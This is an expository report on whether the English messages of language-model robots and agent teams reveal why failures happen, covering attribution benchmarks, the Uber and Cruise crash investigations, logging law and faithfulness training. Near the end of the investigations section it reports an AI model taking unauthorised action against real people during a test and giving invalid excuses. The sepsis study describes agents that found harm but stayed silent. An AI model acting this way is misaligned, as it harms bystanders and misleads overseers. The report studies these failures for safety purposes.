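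None of the four rates measures how often the text steers the car, and averaging them would be meaningless. Only one of these studies, by Nguyen and colleagues, replaced Alpamayo's text, so the evidence that the text steers the car comes from a few dozen simulated drives on unfamiliar images. That evidence is strong on the direction of the effect. The other results don't contradict it, since a text can influence a path without determining it.

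In all the studies, Alpamayo's text also often failed to match the path, whichever rule was used to compare them. A line about slowing for a pedestrian is therefore poor evidence that the car slowed, or that there was a pedestrian, until someone checks the recorded motion and images.

But a false statement about the road can still be the real reason for what the car did. When Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on the suburban street, its text described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. Replacing the text got the car moving in every attempt, so the text was probably what had kept it stopped. Someone reading that log could quite possibly learn why the car had stopped, even though the description of the street was wrong.

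## Can the cause of a failure be found in the messages of a multi-agent system?

Failure attribution is the task of finding which part of a system caused a failure and at what point, for example after a robot drops a mug. Researchers have studied it mostly on teams of language-model agents that work purely in software, where one agent might plan while another searches the web and a third writes code. Like the parts of a robot, these agents coordinate in English and leave a log that people can read.

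In some ways, the causes of a failure should be easier to find in software agents' logs than in a robot's. Physical accidents don't happen between messages, and an engineer can restore a deleted file more exactly than a physical scene. Software agents also have fewer side channels. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose agents passed information to each other only through messages or files in a shared folder. A log that includes those files and the agents' commands covers nearly everything that one agent could have learned from another, whereas the messages in a robot's log don't include what the controller's camera recorded.

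### Naming the agent and the step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains the logs of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 are fairly short and come from teams that a program assembled automatically. The other 58 are longer and come from Magentic-One, a system whose agents have fixed roles. Experts read each log and agreed, over several rounds, on which agent caused the failure and at which step.

They were looking for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let *τᵢ* be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i*. The decisive step *d* is then

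*d* = min { *i* : *Z*( *τᵢ* ) = 0 }

The definition refers to runs that never took place, so the experts had to judge from the log what would have happened.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. The task required a place within a five-minute walk. The agent in charge noted this requirement at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. The browsing agent may have been careless, or the agent in charge may not have passed the requirement on clearly enough.

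The benchmark paper tests three ways for a language model to find the error in a log. In the first, the model receives the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it receives one step at a time and stops when it finds the error. In the third, it repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the error, until one step is left.

Wang and colleagues developed a more elaborate method called CHIEF. A language model divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It links each step to the earlier steps whose results were used in it, and it lists what each subtask needed to succeed. The method then works backwards from the failure, narrowing the search to the subtasks that fell short, then to agents within them, and then to those agents' steps. Finally, it tries to separate causes from consequences. It treats a step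 as a likely cause if the agent had good information but produced a bad result, and it dismisses mistakes that the team later corrected.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that also traces how errors spread and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The table shows how often each method matched the experts when it didn't have the right answer to the team's task.

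| Method | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

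On the short logs, all three simple methods identified the right step less often than random guessing. Identifying the agent was easier, partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. It would be easier still in the kitchen log, where only two modules send messages.

Newer models can do about as well as EMFA without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by prompting them directly. The best step accuracy was 39.3% on the long logs, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 52.4% on the short ones, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 long logs and 63 short ones. Opus 4.8's 11 correct answers out of 28 give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%, so its score doesn't show that it is better than EMFA.

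In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the decisive step from a language model's internal numbers while the model processes the log. They report that it beat the strongest method they compared it with by 9.2 percentage points in step accuracy on the long logs and 5.7 points on the short ones. The best methods of late 2026 probably still miss the labelled step in a large share of logs.

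### What a fuller log adds

Who&When's logs contain each agent's output but not all of its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that the missing input makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. Its logs include each agent's full input, the results of its commands, and a description of the system's design.

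With these full logs, the main method found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the design description, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so their absence accounted for most of the drop in step accuracy.

The kitchen log is closer to the partial kind, since it lacks the planner's full prompt and the camera images.

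Even with full logs, some early mistakes were hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found the step that caused the failure in 52% of cases when that step was in the last third of the log, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan often shows no sign of trouble until later steps fail.

They also define the failure step differently, as the earliest step from which every possible continuation fails:

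*f* = min { *t* : every continuation from step *t* fails }

The choice of definition can change which agent gets the blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, accepts it. Under the Who&When definition, the invented fact is the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker accepted the fact.

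Their definition is hard to apply literally to language models, which choose their words partly at random. Because a team might recover by luck from almost any mistake, failure may not be inevitable until the last step. In practice, their three annotators read the logs and judged when failure had become inevitable. Before discussing their answers, they agreed moderately well on the step, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as legitimate, since analysts can reasonably blame different steps.

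### What does high accuracy show?

Matching every label in Who&When would show that a method agrees with experts who read the same logs. If the real cause of a failure was missing from a log, the experts would have had to blame something else, and the method would be marked correct for blaming it too. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the benchmark can show that an attribution is plausible, but not that it is faithful. High accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the messages contain the real causes of failures.

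CHIEF and EMFA both include a check called counterfactual, in which a language model reads the log and judges whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. Neither method runs the agents again. Liao and colleagues point out that the experts made the labels in the same way.

TraceElephant lets engineers rerun the team. One of its methods changes the input at a suspected step, restarts the team from there and observes the next three steps. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. But people assigned TraceElephant's labels by reading, so if a rerun exposed a cause they had missed, the benchmark would count it as an error. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about how much reruns can reveal.

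Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts one error and lets the agents continue. According to Jin and colleagues, it keeps only the cases where the error makes the run fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *AgenTracer* also uses reruns and planted errors to label failures. These labels are much better evidence of cause, though planted errors may be easier to find than errors agents make on their own.

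A failure that nobody planted requires a different test. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at a suspected step, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times to measure how much the outcomes change. This is the replacement test described earlier, applied to a whole team. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the outcome, and notes that an effective fix need not address the earliest cause. For example, a soft mat on the kitchen floor would have saved the mug, but the lack of a mat doesn't explain why the gripper dropped it.

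Reruns can also mislead if they don't start from the same state as the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a software environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

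The saved states left out the software's current position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The task's final result was the same in every case, so comparing only the results wouldn't have exposed the problem. A robot has many more conditions that are easy to leave out, such as how much coffee is in the mug or whether the handle is wet.

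### Causes that no single message contains

Cemri and colleagues published a widely used classification of multi-agent failures in 2025. Srinivasan and colleagues describe its three groups as flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say its 14 types of failure came from 150 logs, while *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the number of logs as more than 1,600, so Cemri and colleagues probably applied the categories to a larger collection later.

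A list like this helps an investigator think of possible causes, but finding one of the 14 types in a log doesn't show that it caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues reported that poor checking "appear[s] frequently even in successful runs", as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note. If a robot's planner often skips a check and usually succeeds anyway, a skipped check before a dropped mug may be a coincidence.

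Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a collection of attacks on software agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful content had arrived in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied a cause that is even harder to find in a single message. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

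Across five Anthropic models, the single agents' programs caught on average about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs. The gap ranged from about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 59 for Claude Mythos Preview. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, found that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it.

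When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the gap shrank from 24 points to 4, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that wasn't statistically significant. They caution that neither share is a causal estimate, because they observed the agents' behaviour and didn't assign it at random.

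Changing the team gave more direct evidence. When the project manager had to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, the share of sepsis cases the teams caught rose by 26 points. On the news task, this change alone made little difference.

In some runs, a single message would have revealed the cause. In the study, an agent counted as deflecting responsibility only if it acknowledged the harm and explicitly left the repair to someone else, so a reader who found such a message would have a good clue.

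But the language model found evidence that an agent had discovered the harm in only about 27% of the ordinary teams' sepsis runs. In the rest, there was probably no message about the missed patients because no agent had found out about them. Some agents found the harm but finished their work without mentioning it. An investigator could find the bad test result in such an agent's transcript, but no message explaining why the agent did nothing.

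Any of the nine agents could have tested the finished program, so correcting many different steps might have saved the run. Under the Who&When definition, the cause is the earliest of these steps, which is probably the message in which the project manager divided the work into eight parts. Oddly, that message could describe all eight parts correctly and still be the cause, because it left out a ninth job, testing the whole program. The researchers found the pattern by comparing many runs of teams and single agents, which nobody could do with one log.

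A robot's designers can leave a necessary check out of every module. For example, the perception module might report that the gripper is holding a mug, and the planner might continue whenever it receives that report. If neither module checks whether the grip is secure, the robot can drop the mug even though every message was true.

### Who dropped the mug?

The same kind of test can be applied to the kitchen log. Suppose an investigator has only its eight lines and must name the module and line responsible for the dropped mug.

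The log's only explanation, in line 7, is that the mug slipped because the handle was wet. If that is right, the planner made a mistake in line 3 when it told the arm to pick up the mug by the handle. The investigator therefore names the planner and line 3.

To test this answer, an engineer sets up the same counter again and runs the robot 50 times under each of five conditions. The results are invented.

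| What the engineer changed | Times the mug fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with a dry handle | 40 of 50 |
| Wetted the handle | 41 of 50 |
| Changed line 3 to "Pick up the red mug by the rim" | 39 of 50 |
| Kept line 3, but guided the gripper to the handle by hand | 3 of 50 |
| Changed line 4 to "The gripper is holding the red mug loosely by the rim" | 15 of 50 |

Whether the mug fell depended mostly on where the gripper closed. Water and the wording of line 3 made almost no difference. The controller had been gripping the rim regardless of the instruction, and when the engineer guided it to the handle, the mug rarely fell. By the formula used for the thyroid diagnoses, the controller's choice of grip contributed to at least (0.80 − 0.06) / 0.80 of the falls, or about 92%.

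The investigator had named the wrong module, and reading the messages more carefully would not have guaranteed the right answer. All eight messages come from the perception module or the planner. The controller, which doesn't send messages, made its mistake between lines 3 and 4. A method that has to choose one of the eight lines and blame its sender can never identify the controller. Teams of software agents have this problem less often, because an agent's commands usually appear in the log under its name.

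The last row of the table shows that when line 4 described the loose grip, the planner told the arm to move slowly and keep the mug level, and the mug fell much less often. Under the Who&When definition, the controller's grasp is still the decisive error because it came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the answer depends on the perception module's job. If it was supposed to check the quality of the grip, the failure step is line 4, even though that line was true. The log doesn't record what each module was supposed to check, so the investigator would need the robot's design documents.

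If the failure step is the one that makes failure inevitable, the answer changes again. The mug reached the rack in 10 of the 50 unchanged runs despite the bad grip, so the failure step can't come before the mug left the gripper. If the failure is that the mug never reached the dishwasher, even the fall may not be the failure step, because in line 8 the planner sends the arm to pick the mug up.

The reruns took much more work than reading the log. At a minute and a half each, including resetting the counter, 250 runs would take more than six hours. Rerunning a task in software also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues report that FAMAS, which reruns the failed task many times and compares the results, used about 432,000 tokens per long log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. When both methods had the right answer to the task, FAMAS picked the same step as the experts in 41.4% of the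 long logs, compared with 29.3% for CHIEF.

The log can still help the engineer decide what to test first. Line 3 specifies the handle, but no later report confirms that the gripper took hold of it, so the engineer has a reason to check the grip before looking for water.

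## What do accident investigators rely on, and what must a robot record?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published investigation of an accident in which a language model ran a physical robot. The closest cases are two self-driving car crashes, in 2018 and 2023, and a 2026 incident with a software-only language-model agent. In both crashes the investigators had detailed logs, but they couldn't have reached some of their main findings without also having design documents, settings and recorded sensor data.

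### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

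The investigators also reconstructed what the software did. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
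| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between the next lane and stationary | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency and held back its response |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

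The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. When the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept losing the evidence of her movement. Even when a classification lasted long enough for it to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

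### Why a wrong label was good evidence

"Vehicle" was a false description of the woman, but it accurately recorded the value that the next part of the software used. The path predictor applied a known rule to the classification, and the motion planner compared the predicted path with the car's own. The investigators could therefore follow the calculation from "other" to "stationary" to "not in the car's path", and see why the car did not brake. They could also work out that if the software had continually classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

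Suppose the perception module had instead written "There is a vehicle in the next lane" and sent it, along with the camera images, to a vision-language model serving as the planner. The sentence would look just as informative in a log, but the investigators could not have learned from any design document how the planner combined it with the images, so they would have needed a replacement test.

Even in Uber's software, the recorded classifications were only part of the input. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors not included in the agency's timeline.

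The record also helped to explain why the car slowed from about 45 mph to 39 mph in the last four seconds. It had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction. The software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before the impact, when it still predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path. Someone who had only the car's speed and the time at which it detected an object could easily have mistaken the slowing for a late reaction to her.

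Most of this evidence came from Uber. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the company supplied a summary of the events and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data, from which they built the timeline. They could check part of the timeline independently because Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's motion for the last several seconds. The two sets of data agreed. The investigators couldn't check the classifications this way, because only Uber's software produced them.

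### What the settings explained

The log shows that the car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then did almost nothing for a second. The log alone could suggest a brake fault, a slow computer or a lost command. The design documents show that the software was working as intended.

Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

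At the permitted rate, the brakes would have needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The stopping distance from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *b* is

*d* = *v*² / 2*b*

The car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the maximum braking Uber's software allowed, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if that braking had begun instantly. Police estimated that the car could physically brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Brakes take time to respond, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. The collision was unavoidable within the software's limits, and a reader who didn't know those limits would struggle to understand a log entry recording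 that judgement.

The sequence of events also didn't show the setting that switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

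Uber ran a different test, feeding the recorded sensor data from the crash into software from September 2018. This version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and no longer suppressed emergency braking. Uber told the NTSB that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version contained other changes too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions. Uber could have isolated it by changing only that rule in the old software and running the same data again.

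### Why the Cruise car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) published the results with many technical details blacked out.

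Exponent traced the second movement to a wrong value in the software. When the car hit the woman, most of her body was hidden from the laser sensors used to locate the impact. The software relied on an inaccurate estimate of her position and recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. The car therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

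The car was already in the outermost lane. It moved anyway because its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the car's position as a place to stop. A log of what the car detected and decided would include the pullover, but an investigator would need the map to explain why the car began to pull over.

Exponent also used the design rules to rule out the software's failure to keep classifying the pedestrian correctly as the cause of the dragging. The software had repeatedly lost track of her in the last second before the impact, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. Cruise's collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian, so the lost classification didn't change what the car did after the impact, but the error in her position did.

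The car finally stopped because the software detected a mismatch in wheel rotation caused by the trapped woman, but it never recognised that anyone was underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. Investigators could establish this only because the car had stored both the images and the software's interpretation of them.

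Good records don't settle every dispute. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had requested full braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the car could have stopped in time, and that braking even slightly later might have reduced her injuries. They disagree about how quickly a computer driver should be expected to react, which can't be determined from a log.

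Parts of Cruise's software were also harder to explain than Uber's classification rules. A neural network predicted where people and vehicles would go. Exponent could report that the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car were consistent with a collision, and that the software didn't account for that collision when it planned the Cruise car's path. The public parts of Exponent's report don't explain how the network made these predictions. A robot built from language models has many more components of this kind.

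To reach these findings, Exponent inspected the car, went through the recorded data frame by frame, read Cruise's engineering documents and Cruise's analysis of the crash, and interviewed Cruise's engineers. It warned that it couldn't guarantee that what Cruise had supplied was accurate or complete.

### Testing an agent's stated excuse

Investigators often can't follow a rule from a recorded value to a language-model agent's action, but they can rerun the model in a copy of the original situation and question it there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people unconnected to the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

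In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the people were simulated as part of the test, which could explain its behaviour. If that belief was the cause, the model should have held back when it had good reason to think the people were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test and ran the model in them. They examined its actions and reasoning and asked it directly about the limits of its task. The model often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Its reasons for concluding that the people were simulated were often invalid.

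The model's answer to a direct question was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. An investigator who had only interviewed it would probably have expected it to leave real people alone. A kitchen robot's answer about whether it would ever put a sharp knife within a child's reach may be unreliable in the same way.

The replays give good reason to doubt the stated excuse, but they don't prove that the belief had no influence. They took place in simulations, and the model may have suspected this while it acted, even if it answered differently when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

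### Would English messages meet the legal requirements?

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will require some robots to keep records, though mostly not the ones these investigators needed. Its Annex III covers machinery that can operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The control system of such a machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making of its software-based safety systems, and these data must remain available for one year. A separate rule requires a log, kept for five years, of the safety software versions installed after the machine goes on sale.

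A log of English messages would rarely be enough. In the kitchen robot, the relevant safety system might be a program that stops the arm when a hand comes near. The message "Pick up the red mug by the handle" doesn't record that program's decisions. If the builders gave the safety function to the planner, the planner's messages would record what it decided but not necessarily how. It may also be debatable whether a neural network that stops learning before the robot is sold counts as self-evolving.

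The Machinery Regulation allows both kinds of record to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies with its safety requirements. It doesn't give an injured person a right to see the records.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is broader but less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when the system may present a risk, monitor it after it goes on sale and monitor its operation. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Many household robots may not count as high-risk.

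Time-stamped English messages could plausibly satisfy much of Article 12, because it requires a record of relevant events but generally not the reasons for them or the sensor data behind them. Line 6 of the kitchen log, which reports the mug on the floor, records such an event. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a log that doesn't reveal that the controller gripped the rim. If the perception module missed the fall, the log might fall short because it would omit the risky event.

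In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" for accident investigation. Modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. That information could include English messages, but they can't replace the sensor data. IEEE 7001, a standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. A builder can use it to specify how much an investigator should be able to find out, but no general law requires a robot to meet it.

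### What a replay needs

An engineer who wants to do for a kitchen robot what Uber did with its crash data needs more than any of these laws requires. The output *y* of a module, whether a message or a motor command, is the result of a calculation:

*y* = *F*( *x*, *h* ; *v*, *s*, *r* )

Here *x* is the sensor input that the module received, *h* is the text it received or had in memory, *v* is the version of the model, *s* is its settings, and *r* is the random numbers it used. If any of these is missing, the engineer can't be sure of reproducing *y*. If a replay with a changed message then gives a different movement, the missing item may have caused the difference.

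| What to record | In the kitchen | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| All text that each module received or wrote | The planner's full prompt and notes, not just line 3 | A request from the user that decided the choice is lost |
| Sensor input as each module received it | The image that the controller used at 1.3 seconds, after any cropping | Nobody can tell whether the handle was visible |
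| Model and software versions | The controller's exact trained parameters | A newer version may grip the handle and hide the fault |
| Settings and stored maps | The limit on grip force, the interval between success checks | A deliberate delay looks like a malfunction |
| Random seeds and the position in the random sequence | The starting noise for the controller's movements | The replay departs from the original for no visible reason |
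| Times at which each module received and sent data | When the planner received line 4, as well as when it was written | A movement is matched with text that the module hadn't yet used |
| Commands sent and the robot's measured response | Target positions, joint angles and the force on the gripper | A planned grip on the rim looks the same as a hand that slipped off the handle |

The last row matters most for the dropped mug because the controller's commands are the only direct record of what it decided to do.

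Sensor data take up far more space than the rest of the record. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 0.9 megabytes. Three cameras each supplying ten such images per second produce about 100 gigabytes per hour, while the eight messages in the kitchen log would fit in a kilobyte. Ordinary video compression would greatly reduce the total, but it changes the pixels slightly, and a neural network may respond to the difference. The robot can avoid this problem by compressing the images before its modules use them, so that the stored version is exactly what they received.

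Another option is to record over old data continuously and save the last five minutes, about 8 gigabytes, when something goes wrong. This also limits how much footage of people's homes the robot keeps. But it loses evidence of any cause from before those five minutes, and it works only if the robot detects the failure.

The model versions can be harder to keep than the images. If the planner runs on another company's servers, the robot's builder can usually store only the model's name and version, and the company may later withdraw that model. Even with the same model and seed, the output can vary, because rounding in the calculations may depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. The engineer may then have to run each replay many times and compare how often each message occurs.

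Before changing anything, the engineer should replay the original record and check that it reproduces the logged messages and commands. A mismatch means that the record is incomplete or that some variation is beyond the engineer's control. If the replay matches, the engineer can change line 3 to "Pick up the red mug by the rim" and see whether the controller plans a different grip, a test that could take seconds and doesn't require a physical mug.

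The replay becomes unreliable once the changed movement begins. The stored images show the counter as it looked while the arm was reaching for the rim, so they don't match what the camera would see if the arm reached for the handle instead. Uber's test had the same limit. Uber could estimate when the new software would have braked, but the recorded data couldn't show how the car would have moved afterwards. To find out whether the mug would have reached the dishwasher, the engineer needs to use a good simulator or repeat the task with a real mug.

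## Can messages be made more faithful, and at what cost?

A replay can show an engineer which messages affected a robot's movements, but only after something has gone wrong. Builders can also try to make the messages more faithful from the start. They can reward a model when its text and actions agree, choose actions according to the text, cut off the side channels, or avoid training that penalises the model for what its text reveals. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and many builders are instead replacing the text with vectors that people can't read.

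### Rewarding text that fits the driving

Reinforcement learning can improve a car's driving without improving the text it produces. Foutter and colleagues compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after such training on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator checked both versions' texts against the camera image, judging whether the texts differed and whether each fitted the scene. Training reduced the sideways error in the planned path most reliably where it also improved the text. But the error often fell where neither text fitted the scene, and even where the earlier text was better. If the text had been the main influence on the path, the text and path should have improved together more often.

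The researchers then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to grade the text during training. It checks the five links described earlier, from the camera image through the text to the path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled Pinocchio's 40,000 training records, some of which the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

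Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the planner's reward is:

*r* = −*e* + Σ log *c*( *u*, *v* )

Here *e* is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and *c*(*u*, *v*) is the critic's estimate of the probability that a later stage *v* fits an earlier stage *u*. The sum covers the five links. Because of the logarithm, one broken link lowers the sum more than several doubtful ones. Five links at 0.7 contribute −1.8, while four at 0.95 and one at 0.05 contribute −3.2.

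The planner was trained on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging consistency.

| Training | Path error | All five links consistent | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Then a reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
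| Then a reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Then the reward with Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 points compared with rewarding the path alone, but its path error was about 4% larger. Rewarding the path alone produced nearly half of the total improvement in consistency over the starting model. A model that plans better paths probably carries out its stated manoeuvres more often.

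Even with Pinocchio, 39% of the records had at least one broken link. If links had failed independently, about 66% would have, so broken links tend to occur together. A reader who finds one therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the record.

Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the finished planners, so a planner could have gained points by learning Gemini's mistakes. As with NVIDIA's agreement reward, a higher score also needn't mean that the text influences the path more. One comparison model came closer to addressing influence, because its training graded the reasoning by swapping in alternatives from stored runs. Its overall consistency was 43.9%, almost the same as with the path reward alone, but this score doesn't measure influence, so the result doesn't show that the swaps failed.

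Foutter and colleagues also tested unusual situations by using Gemini to paint hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 of the German scenes. The strictest score counted only scenes where the text identified the hazard and the path responded to it. The planner trained with Pinocchio scored 7.6% and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.6%, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. These scores amount to about five scenes and three scenes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

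Text and path were also scored separately. With Pinocchio, the path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%), but the text did so in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the car's plan responded to a hazard and its text did not, even after training meant to make the text faithful.

### Keeping only the text that predicts the movement

Builders can also select the text before training on it. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, start from recorded demonstrations. For each one, a model that knows the movement *a* and the context *c* proposes several explanations *z*. Each explanation gets a weight:

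*w*( *z* ) = *p*( *z*, *a* | *c* ) / *q*( *z* | *c*, *a* )

The numerator is the probability that the model, without knowing the right movement in advance, would write *z* and then make that movement. The denominator is the probability of proposing *z* when the movement is already known. The weights favour text that leads to the right movement over text that only explains it well afterwards. The researchers use these weights to sample one explanation per demonstration, then train a new controller on the result.

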